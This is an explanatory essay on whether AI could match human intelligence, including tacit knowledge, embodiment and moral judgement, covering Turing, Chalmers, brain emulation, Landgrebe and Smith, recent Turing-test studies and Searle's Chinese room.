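# Whether AI can match the full range of human intelligence, including moral judgement

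## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, though researchers disagree about which tasks belong on the list. Mathematicians, philosophers, sociologists and engineers have disagreed since the first electronic computers about whether anyone can build such a system, a question older than the term AGI. Much of the dispute concerns abilities that people find hard to describe even in themselves, such as knowing something without being able to put it into words, knowing it through the body, and telling right from wrong. The system in question is nearly always a digital computer running a program, and in recent years the program has usually been a large language model, the kind behind chatbots.

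### From the imitation game to language models

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, gave the debate its modern form. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Typing keeps voice, looks and strength from affecting the result, so only intellectual ability counts. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with roughly a billion binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance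 of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Some researchers now think this has happened, though later than he expected.

Turing also considered how to build the machine. He estimated that about sixty people working at his own speed would need fifty years to write the whole program by hand. He preferred to write a simple "child" program and educate it, partly through rewards and punishments. He remarked that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil.

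For several decades, many of the best-known AI projects were rule-based. In rule-based AI, people write down what they know as explicit rules and facts, and a program applies them. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) list as landmarks the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented in 1961 as a program that simulates human thought, and the CYC project of the 1980s, which aimed to reproduce common-sense reasoning. The method's obvious weakness is that someone must first be able to state the knowledge. According to Dietrich and colleagues, disappointment with such projects drove researchers to other designs, including the neural network, a large web of simple calculating units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from data, without anyone writing rules into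 the network.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train first to predict text, then to follow instructions and solve problems. They split an enormous collection of text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Given a stretch of this text, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts each weight slightly to lower −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. This makes that token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns a great deal of grammar, fact and style that no one entered by hand. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, on ratings of which of two answers is better, and on mathematical or programming problems where a computer can check the result and reward success. The trained model produces its reply one token at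 a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Many current models also accept images and sound, and developers connect them to tools such as web search.

### Three things "match" can mean

The most modest claim is that a machine performs as well as a person on the same tasks. The imitation game tests only this claim, since the interrogator sees nothing but the answers.

Claiming that a machine does these tasks the way a person does goes further than claiming that it can do them. Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but set it aside because he thought a machine that played the imitation game well would have shown enough. That is not enough for anyone who wants to understand people. Dietrich and colleagues point out that researchers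 have no convincing evidence that brains learn by back-propagation, the calculation used in training to work out which way to shift each of a network's weights. We can therefore learn little about human thought from a network's success or, as they put it, "Emulation is not explanation." The difference can also matter to people with no interest in psychology, because two systems that agree on every familiar case may disagree on an unfamiliar one.

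The most demanding claim is that the machine has the same inner life as a person. In a 1949 lecture that Turing quotes, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would accept that machine equals brain only when a machine wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols". This claim matters for morality. In *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, Boden considers whether people should admit a human-level AGI to their moral community, so that they would respect its interests, praise and blame its actions, and argue with it about right and wrong. She thinks respect for its interests would depend largely on whether people credited it with phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it feels like to be that system. She finds no consensus among philosophers on the matter.

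### Three strengths of "cannot"

"A machine cannot do that" can also have stronger or weaker meanings. In its strongest sense, it means that no computer of any size or design could ever do it. Only an argument from logic, mathematics or the nature of minds could support that claim. Turing knew of one possible argument, which was partly his own work. For any given digital computer, even one with unlimited storage, there are yes-or-no questions that it will answer wrongly or never answer. He replied that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.

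A weaker claim is that human-level AI is possible in principle but out of reach in practice, because it needs more resources, data or understanding than people can muster. The estimate of sixty programmers working for fifty years concerns these practical limits. So does the complaint by Dietrich and colleagues that no one knows how human intelligence works, either as a procedure or at the level of nerve cells.

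A still weaker claim is that present methods cannot produce AI that matches the full range of human intelligence, though other methods might. One example is the doubt that "scaling", or making networks larger and training them on more data, will be enough to produce AGI.

The distinction matters because the best current model's failure at a task is evidence about present methods, but almost no evidence about what is possible in principle. A success refutes all three claims for that task. Turing suspected that most confident statements about what machines can never do, including "tell right from wrong", were generalizations from the thousands of machines people had seen, each clumsy and built for one purpose.

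Ada Lovelace and the physicist Douglas Hartree answered different questions about what machines can do. Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century, "has no pretensions to originate anything". She was describing one machine and what people knew how to make it do. A century later, Hartree replied that this did not rule out a machine that would "think for itself", which was a claim about what people might build. Turing agreed with Hartree and observed that Lovelace had spoken from the evidence she had.

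Turing and Jefferson meant different things by "match". Turing imagined an oral examination in which the machine defends its sonnet, explaining why "a winter's day" would not do as well as "a summer's day", and he doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a sustained performance like this as an easy contrivance. Turing may have been right about that, but Jefferson had also said that no mechanism could *feel* pleasure at its successes, and the examination does not test for feeling. The same thing happens now when an engineer cites a high score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which developers score AI systems) and a philosopher answers that the system understands nothing, though the two may not disagree about any fact.

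There is still a real disagreement about whether a machine can match people in one of the three senses without matching them in the others. If doing everything people do requires doing some of it in the way they do, or having feelings as they have them, then a machine without these will eventually fail at some of the tasks too. If it requires neither, a machine could lack both and still do every task.

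### A nurse at a bedside

An invented case illustrates the disputed abilities. A hospice nurse starts her night shift with a man who has advanced cancer. The figures on his chart have not changed since the afternoon, but when she enters the room she is sure he is worse. She takes his arm to turn him, feels it stiffen, loosens her grip and waits until he relaxes. In the corridor his daughter asks whether she has time to go home and sleep, and the nurse has to decide what to tell her.

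Her certainty that he is worse draws on tacit knowledge, which is what a person knows or can do but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension*, as infed's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* reports, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a face: people can pick one they know out of a million and usually cannot say how. (The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds.)

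Clinicians describe recognising dying in similar terms. Taylor, Dowding and Johnson interviewed 19 doctors, nurses and care assistants on the cancer and heart wards of an English hospital for *Clinical decision making in the recognition of dying* (2017). The staff could list signs, such as breathlessness or trouble with eating and drinking, but struggled to say how they combined them. One senior nurse spoke of "a sixth sense". A senior heart doctor was fairly certain that four specialists shown ten patients would all pick out the one who would die within three weeks, but found it harder to say how they would know. This skill seems to come from experience. Nurses training in anaesthesia, interviewed for *Prerequisites for entry to advanced nurse practitioner studies* (2024), themselves used the phrase "tacit knowledge" for spotting a decline before the monitor shows it, and one said it takes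 years of seeing very ill patients.

People can feel sure and be wrong. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, cite several studies in which nurses' worry came before any measurable change in vital signs, and some hospital warning systems now accept worry as a reason to call for help. White, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Specialist palliative medicine physicians and nurses accuracy at predicting imminent death*, tested this sense directly. At a London hospice and a London hospital, nurses judged whether particular patients would die within 72 hours. They were right in 27 of 37 cases, wrong in five and undecided in five. The sample was small and included only patients whom the team already expected to die within two weeks. Still, the result suggests that the nurses' ability is real but fallible.

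Other people may be able to find out what a person knows but "cannot tell". *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* (2020) describes judgement analysis, a method researchers used to investigate the factors that influence clinicians' opinions about imminent death without the clinicians noticing. This knowledge may leave traces in a person's decisions, and a system that learns from examples could in principle pick them up, which rule-based AI could not.

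The nurse's hand on the man's arm involves embodiment, which means having a body that senses, acts and has needs, and whose states shape thought. In *Embodied Ethics* (2021), a newborn-care nurse describes examining a baby's belly. She rests her hand there until the muscles soften, presses with the pads of her fingers, presses a little more firmly, then eases off to feel for the edge of the liver. Her movement and perception are hard to separate because she learns something from each change of pressure and uses it to decide the next. *Touch, communication and affect* (Buono, Nygren and Bianchi-Berthouze, 2025), a review of 36 studies of touch in healthcare, found that some of the literature describes touch as something that carer and patient produce together, each adjusting to the other. A chatbot can't do this because it has no hands. A robot with pressure sensors might be able to, but it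 is unclear whether the nurse's skill also depends on her having been cold, tired or in pain herself.

The nurse needs moral judgement to choose what to tell the daughter. Moral judgement means deciding what is right or wrong in a particular case, in the light of reasons, and the reasons here conflict. The daughter is exhausted, but she may never forgive herself for missing the death, and the nurse could be mistaken. Even the choice of words is a moral one. An experienced nurse in *Practical knowledge of experienced nurses in critical care* (2014) said that sometimes "you have to be a bit cruel" and use the word "die", because a relative's idea of "very bad" differs from a nurse's. Another nurse recalled one family who declined to come in, preferring to remember the man as he had been, and another who were deeply touched that the staff had called them to the bedside. No simple rule about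 calling the family fits both. The nurse has to see which kind of family this is, so her moral judgement also depends on tacit knowledge. An older patient interviewed for *What matters in end-of-life communication with nursing staff* (2025) could not tell a nurse to do this or that, and said the nurse "must be able to sense it a little bit".

Turing agreed that no one can write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for traffic lights, which might one day show red and green together. But he rejected the conclusion that a machine must fail here because it follows rules. People without a complete set of rules of conduct may still be subject to complete laws of behaviour, which are natural regularities such as squeaking when pinched, and something subject to such laws could be a machine. The lack of complete rules of conduct is a much stronger objection to rule-based AI than to computers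 in general.

Suppose a program predicted the man's death more reliably than the nurse did, and suggested a sentence to say to the daughter that experienced nurses judged better than the nurse's own. The program would have matched her at two of her tasks. That would leave open whether it had weighed the daughter's exhaustion as a reason, or cared about the daughter at all.

### The positions

Six positions on the question have serious defenders. The first is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. A bolder view is that machines already have human-level intelligence, and that critics hold them to standards they would never apply to a person. Other researchers think human-level AI is possible but expect it to need new methods, because larger versions of today's models will not get there. Others argue that it is mathematically impossible,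 because no computer can adequately model a system like the human mind. A fifth group thinks the obstacle is that intelligence needs a body and an upbringing among other people. Finally, some philosophers hold that a machine might give the right answer to a moral question without having judged what was right.

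## The argument that a machine could do anything a brain does

The first position starts from the brain being a physical organ. Its defenders reason roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern everything it does.
3. A universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, can simulate any finite physical system.
4. So some program behaves as a person does, including when the person decides what is right or wrong.

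The claim about universal computers is the physical Church-Turing thesis. The original Church-Turing thesis, from 1936, is that an idealised computer called a Turing machine can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger version, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, whether or not the system is calculating anything. Classical computers cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. A classical computer can still approximate a quantum system as closely as anyone likes, but the time and memory it needs may grow exponentially with the size of the system.

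Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument but set out the physics behind it. If a closed system is in state *ψ*(0) now, its state after time *t* is

*ψ*(*t*) = e^(−*iHt*/*ħ*) *ψ*(0)

where *ħ* is a constant of nature and *H*, the Hamiltonian, encodes the energies of the system's parts and their interactions. Someone who knew *H* and *ψ*(0) for a brain could in principle compute what it would do next. A brain isn't closed, since it exchanges blood, heat and signals with its surroundings, so the calculation would have to cover those as well.

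The argument covers moral judgement without a separate step. When a hospice nurse decides what to tell a patient's daughter, her brain produces what she says, so a simulation that gets the brain right would get this right too. Nobody would have to write down the rules she follows, if she follows any. The argument is about matching people, who often judge badly, so the simulation would also copy the nurse's mistakes, and her callousness if she were callous.

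### Chalmers's version

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers made a more modest version of the argument, which does not need perfect simulation. He reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that an emulation would be AI of at least human level. He concluded that there will be human-level AI unless disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stop it. By "machine" he meant a complex system of law-governed parts, as every other organ appears to be. By "emulate" he meant simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

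Critics have attacked each part of the argument. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose denied that any computer could emulate human thought, and J. R. Lucas argued from a theorem of mathematical logic that people surpass every machine. Chalmers replies that engineers need not restrict themselves to ordinary computers. If the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, as Penrose thinks, people might build a device that exploits them too. With this reply, Chalmers can still conclude that people could build a human-level machine, but he gives up the claim that a program would be enough, which is what matters to anyone hoping to build one with computers.

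John Searle and Ned Block raised a different objection, that an emulation might behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside because he measures intelligence only by behaviour. He takes more seriously the possibility that something non-physical affects what the brain does. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the question entirely settled.

His second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The weak point is that little is known about what evolution needed. If human intelligence took an extraordinary run of luck, or a history too complicated to repeat, then the fact that it evolved once is little evidence that engineers could build it.

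### Functionalism and the replacement of neurons

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by reproducing the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

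For the same reason, an emulation of the nurse would choose its words because of whatever made her choose hers. If the daughter's exhaustion swayed her, it would sway the emulation. That would meet the demand that a machine do the task the way a person does. Whether a machine does so can't be established from test scores. Whether the emulation felt anything would still be an open question.

Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, not what they are made of. Pain, for a functionalist, is roughly the state that injury causes and that makes a creature wince, protect the injured part and want relief. Nerve cells can play that role, and on this view silicon can be in pain if it can play the role too. Biological theorists of consciousness hold instead that only living tissue can have experiences. Chalmers admits that nobody has any idea how silicon could be conscious,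 but points out that nobody knows how neurons could be either.

His main argument is a thought experiment. Suppose tiny devices replace the nurse's neurons one at a time. Each device responds to incoming signals just as its neuron did, so the rest of her brain carries on as before and her behaviour never changes. By the time she has no biological neurons left, her experience has either vanished at some point, faded gradually or stayed as it was.

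If a fully conscious person's experience vanished suddenly as her neurons were replaced one by one, then replacing a single neuron would have made her unconscious, which is hard to believe. If it faded, then halfway through she might see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours were as vivid as ever. She would be conscious and thinking clearly, yet badly wrong about her own experience. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that her experience would stay. On his view, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a good enough simulation preserves it. He contrasts this with a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet.

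The thought experiment is persuasive, but it cannot support the claim that a computer can simulate a brain, because it assumes that each device can do what its neuron did. The case against fading also rests on intuition alone. The set-up guarantees that the nurse's reports never change, so she would report vivid colours whether or not they had faded. A biological theorist can accept that the colours would fade and her reports would be wrong. Some patients with brain damage do deny that they are blind, although their brains, unlike hers, no longer work normally.

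Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion applies only to systems organised like a brain. A large language model does not reproduce anyone's neurons, so the argument gives no reason to think that such a model is or isn't conscious.

### What a neural network can represent

The physical argument implies that a suitable program exists, but it does not show what kind of program that is. People who expect it to be a neural network often cite the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko proved the theorem in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved it separately the same year.

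Take any continuous function *f* that turns one list of numbers into another, with inputs from a bounded region *K* that includes its edges. Choose how much error to allow, and call it *ε*. The theorem guarantees a network *g*, with a single layer of units between input and output, such that

‖*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖ < *ε* for every *x* in *K*, where *g*(*x*) = *C σ*(*Ax* + *b*)

Each unit adds up the inputs, weighted by *A*, and adds a constant from *b*. Then *σ*, which can be any continuous function except a polynomial, transforms each sum. The weights in *C* combine the results into the output. With enough units, the network comes within *ε* of the right answer everywhere in *K*. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person senses to what the person does, some network can approximate it.

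Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but object that it proves only that suitable weights exist, and leaves open whether training on a finite amount of data would ever find them. They add that it covers fixed functions on bounded domains, while the world is open and keeps changing. (They also doubt that human behaviour follows any stable function, because they think it is non-ergodic, meaning that one case followed over time can differ from the average over all cases.)

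They are right about training, and that alone means the theorem cannot be used as a forecast. The theorem also sets no limit on the number of units, so the network it requires could be too large to build. Polynomials have a similar property. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that they can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded interval, but that is no reason to expect them to think.

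The restriction to bounded domains is less of a problem in principle. A human life is finite and the senses have a limited range, so one could treat everything the nurse has sensed since birth as a single enormous input. Her learning would then be part of the function rather than a change to it. This doesn't help the engineer, though, because each such history happens only once and no one could collect enough examples to learn from.

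### Three objections to the physical argument

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. As materialists, they accept that the mind is entirely physical. Their objections concern what anyone could know about a brain and how useful a simulation of one would be.

Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out that Deutsch's physical Church-Turing thesis is an unproven conjecture about physics. They think modern physics gives it little support, since its models are mostly incomplete and suit artificial or idealised settings. But the argument about human abilities needs much less than Deutsch's thesis. It requires only that a computer can simulate the brain, rather than every physical system, closely enough to preserve competent behaviour. A nurse's brain warms and cools slightly during a shift, and its cells fire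 somewhat irregularly, but she can still do her job. The objection succeeds only if her job depends on something that no computer can even approximate. Penrose proposes a candidate, but Landgrebe and Smith do not, and they concede that "in-principle simulability" is compatible with their position.

Landgrebe and Smith's objection about measurement is stronger. Using the equation for *ψ*(*t*) would require the Hamiltonian and the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, along with their surroundings. They say that nobody has such a model or could measure the starting state. This is surely true, and it rules out the most literal version of the plan.

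Requiring a particle-by-particle simulation of a particular brain is strange, however. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) makes this point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to their book. He observes that there is no "generic brain" to copy and that human abilities cover a range, so an artificial system need only fall somewhere within it. Two nurses with very different brains can both be good nurses. A simulation may also need far less detail than individual particles. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so 10^26 particles is about a million billion per neuron, and most of what those particles do may make no difference to thought.

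A human-level system also does not have to copy a brain. Rapaport sees no reason to accept the book's premise that "a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system" is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. Chalmers lists machine learning and artificial evolution as other routes. Developers built today's language models without measuring any neurons. Landgrebe and Smith answer that learning from data fails for other reasons, but that is a separate argument, and the number of particles in a brain does not support it.

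Finally, Landgrebe and Smith argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would not be a predictive model of an open environment, because it would reproduce only one of many possible courses of events. That would be a good objection to a recording, but a working simulation connected to sensors would respond to whatever came in, including things the original person never met. The nurse has no predictive model of the open world either. The nurses whom White and colleagues tested sometimes misjudged which patients were about to die, and hospices manage despite such errors. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the human brain can respond adequately to such unpredictable processes "without any preparation", so an exact simulation of that brain could do so too.

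A simulation of a nurse could not forecast for long what the real nurse would do, because small errors in the starting state would grow until the two said different things. Rapaport quotes a passage in which Landgrebe and Smith treat this kind of divergence as ruling out any adequate approximation of a complex system. But the simulated nurse need not be any worse at nursing, just as identical twins can lead different lives and be equally competent. Rapaport adds that people get by with partial models of the world, and would be overwhelmed by detail if they tried to do anything else.

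The three objections leave only a practical doubt about whether anyone can get the information a working emulation needs. Neuroscientists have some evidence on this.

### How far brain emulation has got

Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity and a computer model that fits both. The table shows how far this work has progressed for four animals, using figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

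| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped, neuron by neuron | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | whole nervous system, in about ten individuals | about half |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000, including the nerve cord | whole central nervous system | tens of thousands at most |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | about 1 million |
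| Human | about 86 billion | about 1 cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons fully checked | about 100 with a single probe |

The human sample is about 0.00007 per cent of the brain. The cost of mapping each neuron has nevertheless fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The main recent success has been in mapping flies. In September 2026, The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reported that a male fly's map was complete after about four years of work. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes another team's map, which joined the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. That team found that local circuits near the moving parts control many behaviours, with no single command centre in the brain. A copy of the brain alone would therefore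 not reproduce all of the fly's behaviour.

Computing power looks like the smaller problem. In November 2025 researchers presented a simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic*. That is about one neuron for every 9,000 in a human brain. Other groups have run simulations nearly the size of a human brain by using much simpler artificial neurons. But size is a poor measure of progress, because no one has a complete map of even a mouse's cortex. The Fugaku team built its simulation from databases of cell types and connections, so it does not copy the cortex of any actual mouse.

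*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data, ahead of hardware and algorithms, as the main barrier to emulating a brain. No one has recorded at least 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult because light scatters in deep tissue, so researchers will have to infer what neurons do from how they are connected, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Researchers also don't know which biological details a faithful emulation must include. Neurons and their connections may be enough, or an emulation may also need the brain's non-neural cells, hormones and the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond.

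Copying a living person's brain is harder still. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, which concludes that measurement limits such a copy more than computing power does. Electron microscopes produce the most detailed maps, but they generally need preserved tissue, so they cannot follow a brain as it changes. This is a practical form of Landgrebe and Smith's objection about starting conditions, and they are right on this point. The limit matters less if the goal is a working human-like brain rather than a copy of a particular person's. That brain would still have to work, though, and one assembled from the average wiring of many people might not think like any of them.

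Forecasts depend on what people want to build. The summary of the 2025 report considers emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. For humans it envisages an international effort costing $10 billion or more, a decade or more from now. Maximilian Schons, one of the report's authors, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that a human brain will likely run on a computer within "the next few decades". He bases this partly on new methods that he thinks could map a mouse brain in five years for $100 million, though no one has yet tried them on a whole mouse brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated that mapping one would take up to 17 years and cost more than $7 billion. In November 2026 The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported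 a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, along with doubts about whether it is feasible or would be useful.

Even if all these projects fail, the argument from physics gives good reason to think that human-level AI is possible in principle. Anyone who says that no machine could match a person, at moral judgement or anything else, has to identify something in the brain that affects behaviour and that no machine could reproduce. Nobody has yet shown that such a thing exists.

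But the argument doesn't show how to write or train a suitable program, or whether it would run on a computer that people could afford. Similarly, mathematicians have known for more than a century that perfect play exists in chess, but no one knows what it is. The argument is equally consistent with human-level AI arriving next year and in a thousand years. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see it before about 2040 but thought it more likely than not before 2100, based on his sense of how research was going. He could leave experience out of the argument only because he had defined intelligence by behaviour. Someone who accepts every step about physics but rejects functionalism can expect a machine to say exactly what the nurse would say to the daughter, for the same reasons, without feeling anything.

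## The argument that machines already have human-level intelligence

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an opinion article in the journal *Nature*, that large language models already have human-level intelligence. They defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, explains that they looked for breadth (ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each field).

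Chen and colleagues mainly argue that fairness requires judging machines' understanding as people judge each other's, by conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. In passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that no single test is decisive and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But evidence accumulates, and they think there is already more of it for language models than anyone demands of a person. Anyone who rejects their conclusion therefore has to identify a relevant difference between people and models.

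Chen and colleagues spend much of the article rejecting requirements that they think people would never impose on each other. Language models sometimes state invented facts, but people also have false memories and report them with confidence. Models need far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Models mostly wait for a user to set them a task, but Chen and colleagues would still call the Oracle of Delphi intelligent if it gave accurate answers only when asked. They also think intelligence doesn't require a body, since people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

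Some of these comparisons are better than others. Elisa Freschi, commenting on Daily Nous, objected that models make completely different types of mistakes from people. Another reader pointed out that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her knowledge runs out. This matters to anyone who has to decide which of a model's answers to trust, but it doesn't show that models lack intelligence.

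Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers. A system at the Turing-test level is literate and can hold an adequate conversation. One at the expert level performs at gold-medal standard in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the expert level, and they do not require the superhuman level because so few people reach it.

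### The 2025 Turing test

The best-known result at the Turing-test level comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. (This is Benjamin Bergen; Leon Bergen co-wrote the *Nature* article.) They ran two preregistered experiments on separate groups of people. Each participant exchanged typed messages with another person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which they thought was the person. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's words into questions.

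When the experimenters told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. A machine indistinguishable from a person would score 50 per cent, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people did. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that LLaMa scored 56 per cent with a persona, and that the models scored far lower without one. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the research in 2026, and Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* reports that the study included fifteen-minute conversations as well as five-minute ones.

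GPT-4.5's score is well above the 30 per cent error rate that Turing forecast, though *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this forecast was never the pass mark. The 2025 experiments also set a machine directly against a person, instead of comparing it with a man imitating a woman. The direct contest looks at least as hard for the machine.

It is less clear how much the result shows about intelligence. In an earlier experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked to one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 per cent of conversations, real people in 67 per cent, and ELIZA in 22 per cent, though hardly anyone thinks ELIZA understands anything. Style and social or emotional cues affected their verdicts more than intelligence in the traditional sense. A five-minute chat measures how human a partner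 seems, so a highly intelligent machine that couldn't make small talk could fail.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that it is circular to evaluate a system with the same tests used to build it. Developers train models to produce text that reads as though a thoughtful person wrote it, so it is no surprise when the models do so. This is a good objection to relying on the Turing test. It has less force against the expert tier, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it reads, and Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can.

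### Which tasks count

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in the article. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, which is itself an anthropocentric standard. Yet when critics observe that humans do some cognitive tasks with their bodies, they call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Story says a radio-borne alien might well be intelligent and still lack AGI as they define it, because it could not do what people do with their muscles and senses.

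Chen and colleagues hold that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. They could add that the definition covers only cognitive tasks, and only "almost all" of those. Neither point fully answers Story. A nurse who presses on a baby's belly to find the edge of the liver is working something out, and it seems arbitrary to call this non-cognitive because she does it with her fingers. "Almost all" does allow for exceptions, but it leaves open how many human abilities a system can lack and still qualify. Hawking is also a poor example because, as Will Conner remarked in the same discussion, he was an embodied human being who acted for himself, with technological help.

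Conner also thought the oracle comparison was too hasty. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals when it meets a new situation, which the oracle never does. The hospice nurse noticed that her patient was worse without being asked. A system that could answer every question about him but would never raise the matter lacks something people expect of a competent nurse. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, replied that this is probably a commercial choice, since companies want predictable products and researchers have already built agents that set their own goals. If so, the gap may be easy to close. It still counts against the claim Chen and colleagues made about existing systems, because by their own account those systems did not form independent goals.

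The phrase "human-level" is part of the trouble, because it suggests a single scale. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosopher's blog, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in the article's title is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others. Chen and colleagues can accept much of this, since they require only sufficient breadth and depth and call the result an alien form of intelligence. But uneven abilities make it much harder to judge whether the breadth and depth are sufficient.

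### The Chinese room and the look-up machine

Other critics would be unconvinced even if a machine did every task on the list. Their best-known argument is a thought experiment that John Searle published in 1980. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the symbols by their shapes, follows the book's instructions, and passes out other symbols. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does the same thing. It works on the form of symbols (their syntax) without access to their meaning (their semantics), so he concluded that no program could be enough for understanding.

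The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that two sets of abilities would then share one brain, and that the man could not detect the Chinese-speaking one by introspection. The debate has not moved past this point in more than forty years. Searle's argument depends on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese. That intuition is not very trustworthy for systems so unlike anything people have met, and a Chinese speaker understands the language even though no single neuron in their head does.

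Ali Hasan, also writing on Daily Nous, noticed that the *Nature* article conflicts with Searle's argument but doesn't answer it. Some critics say language models have no internal model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. But the man in Searle's room could answer such questions perfectly and, if Searle is right, understand none of them.

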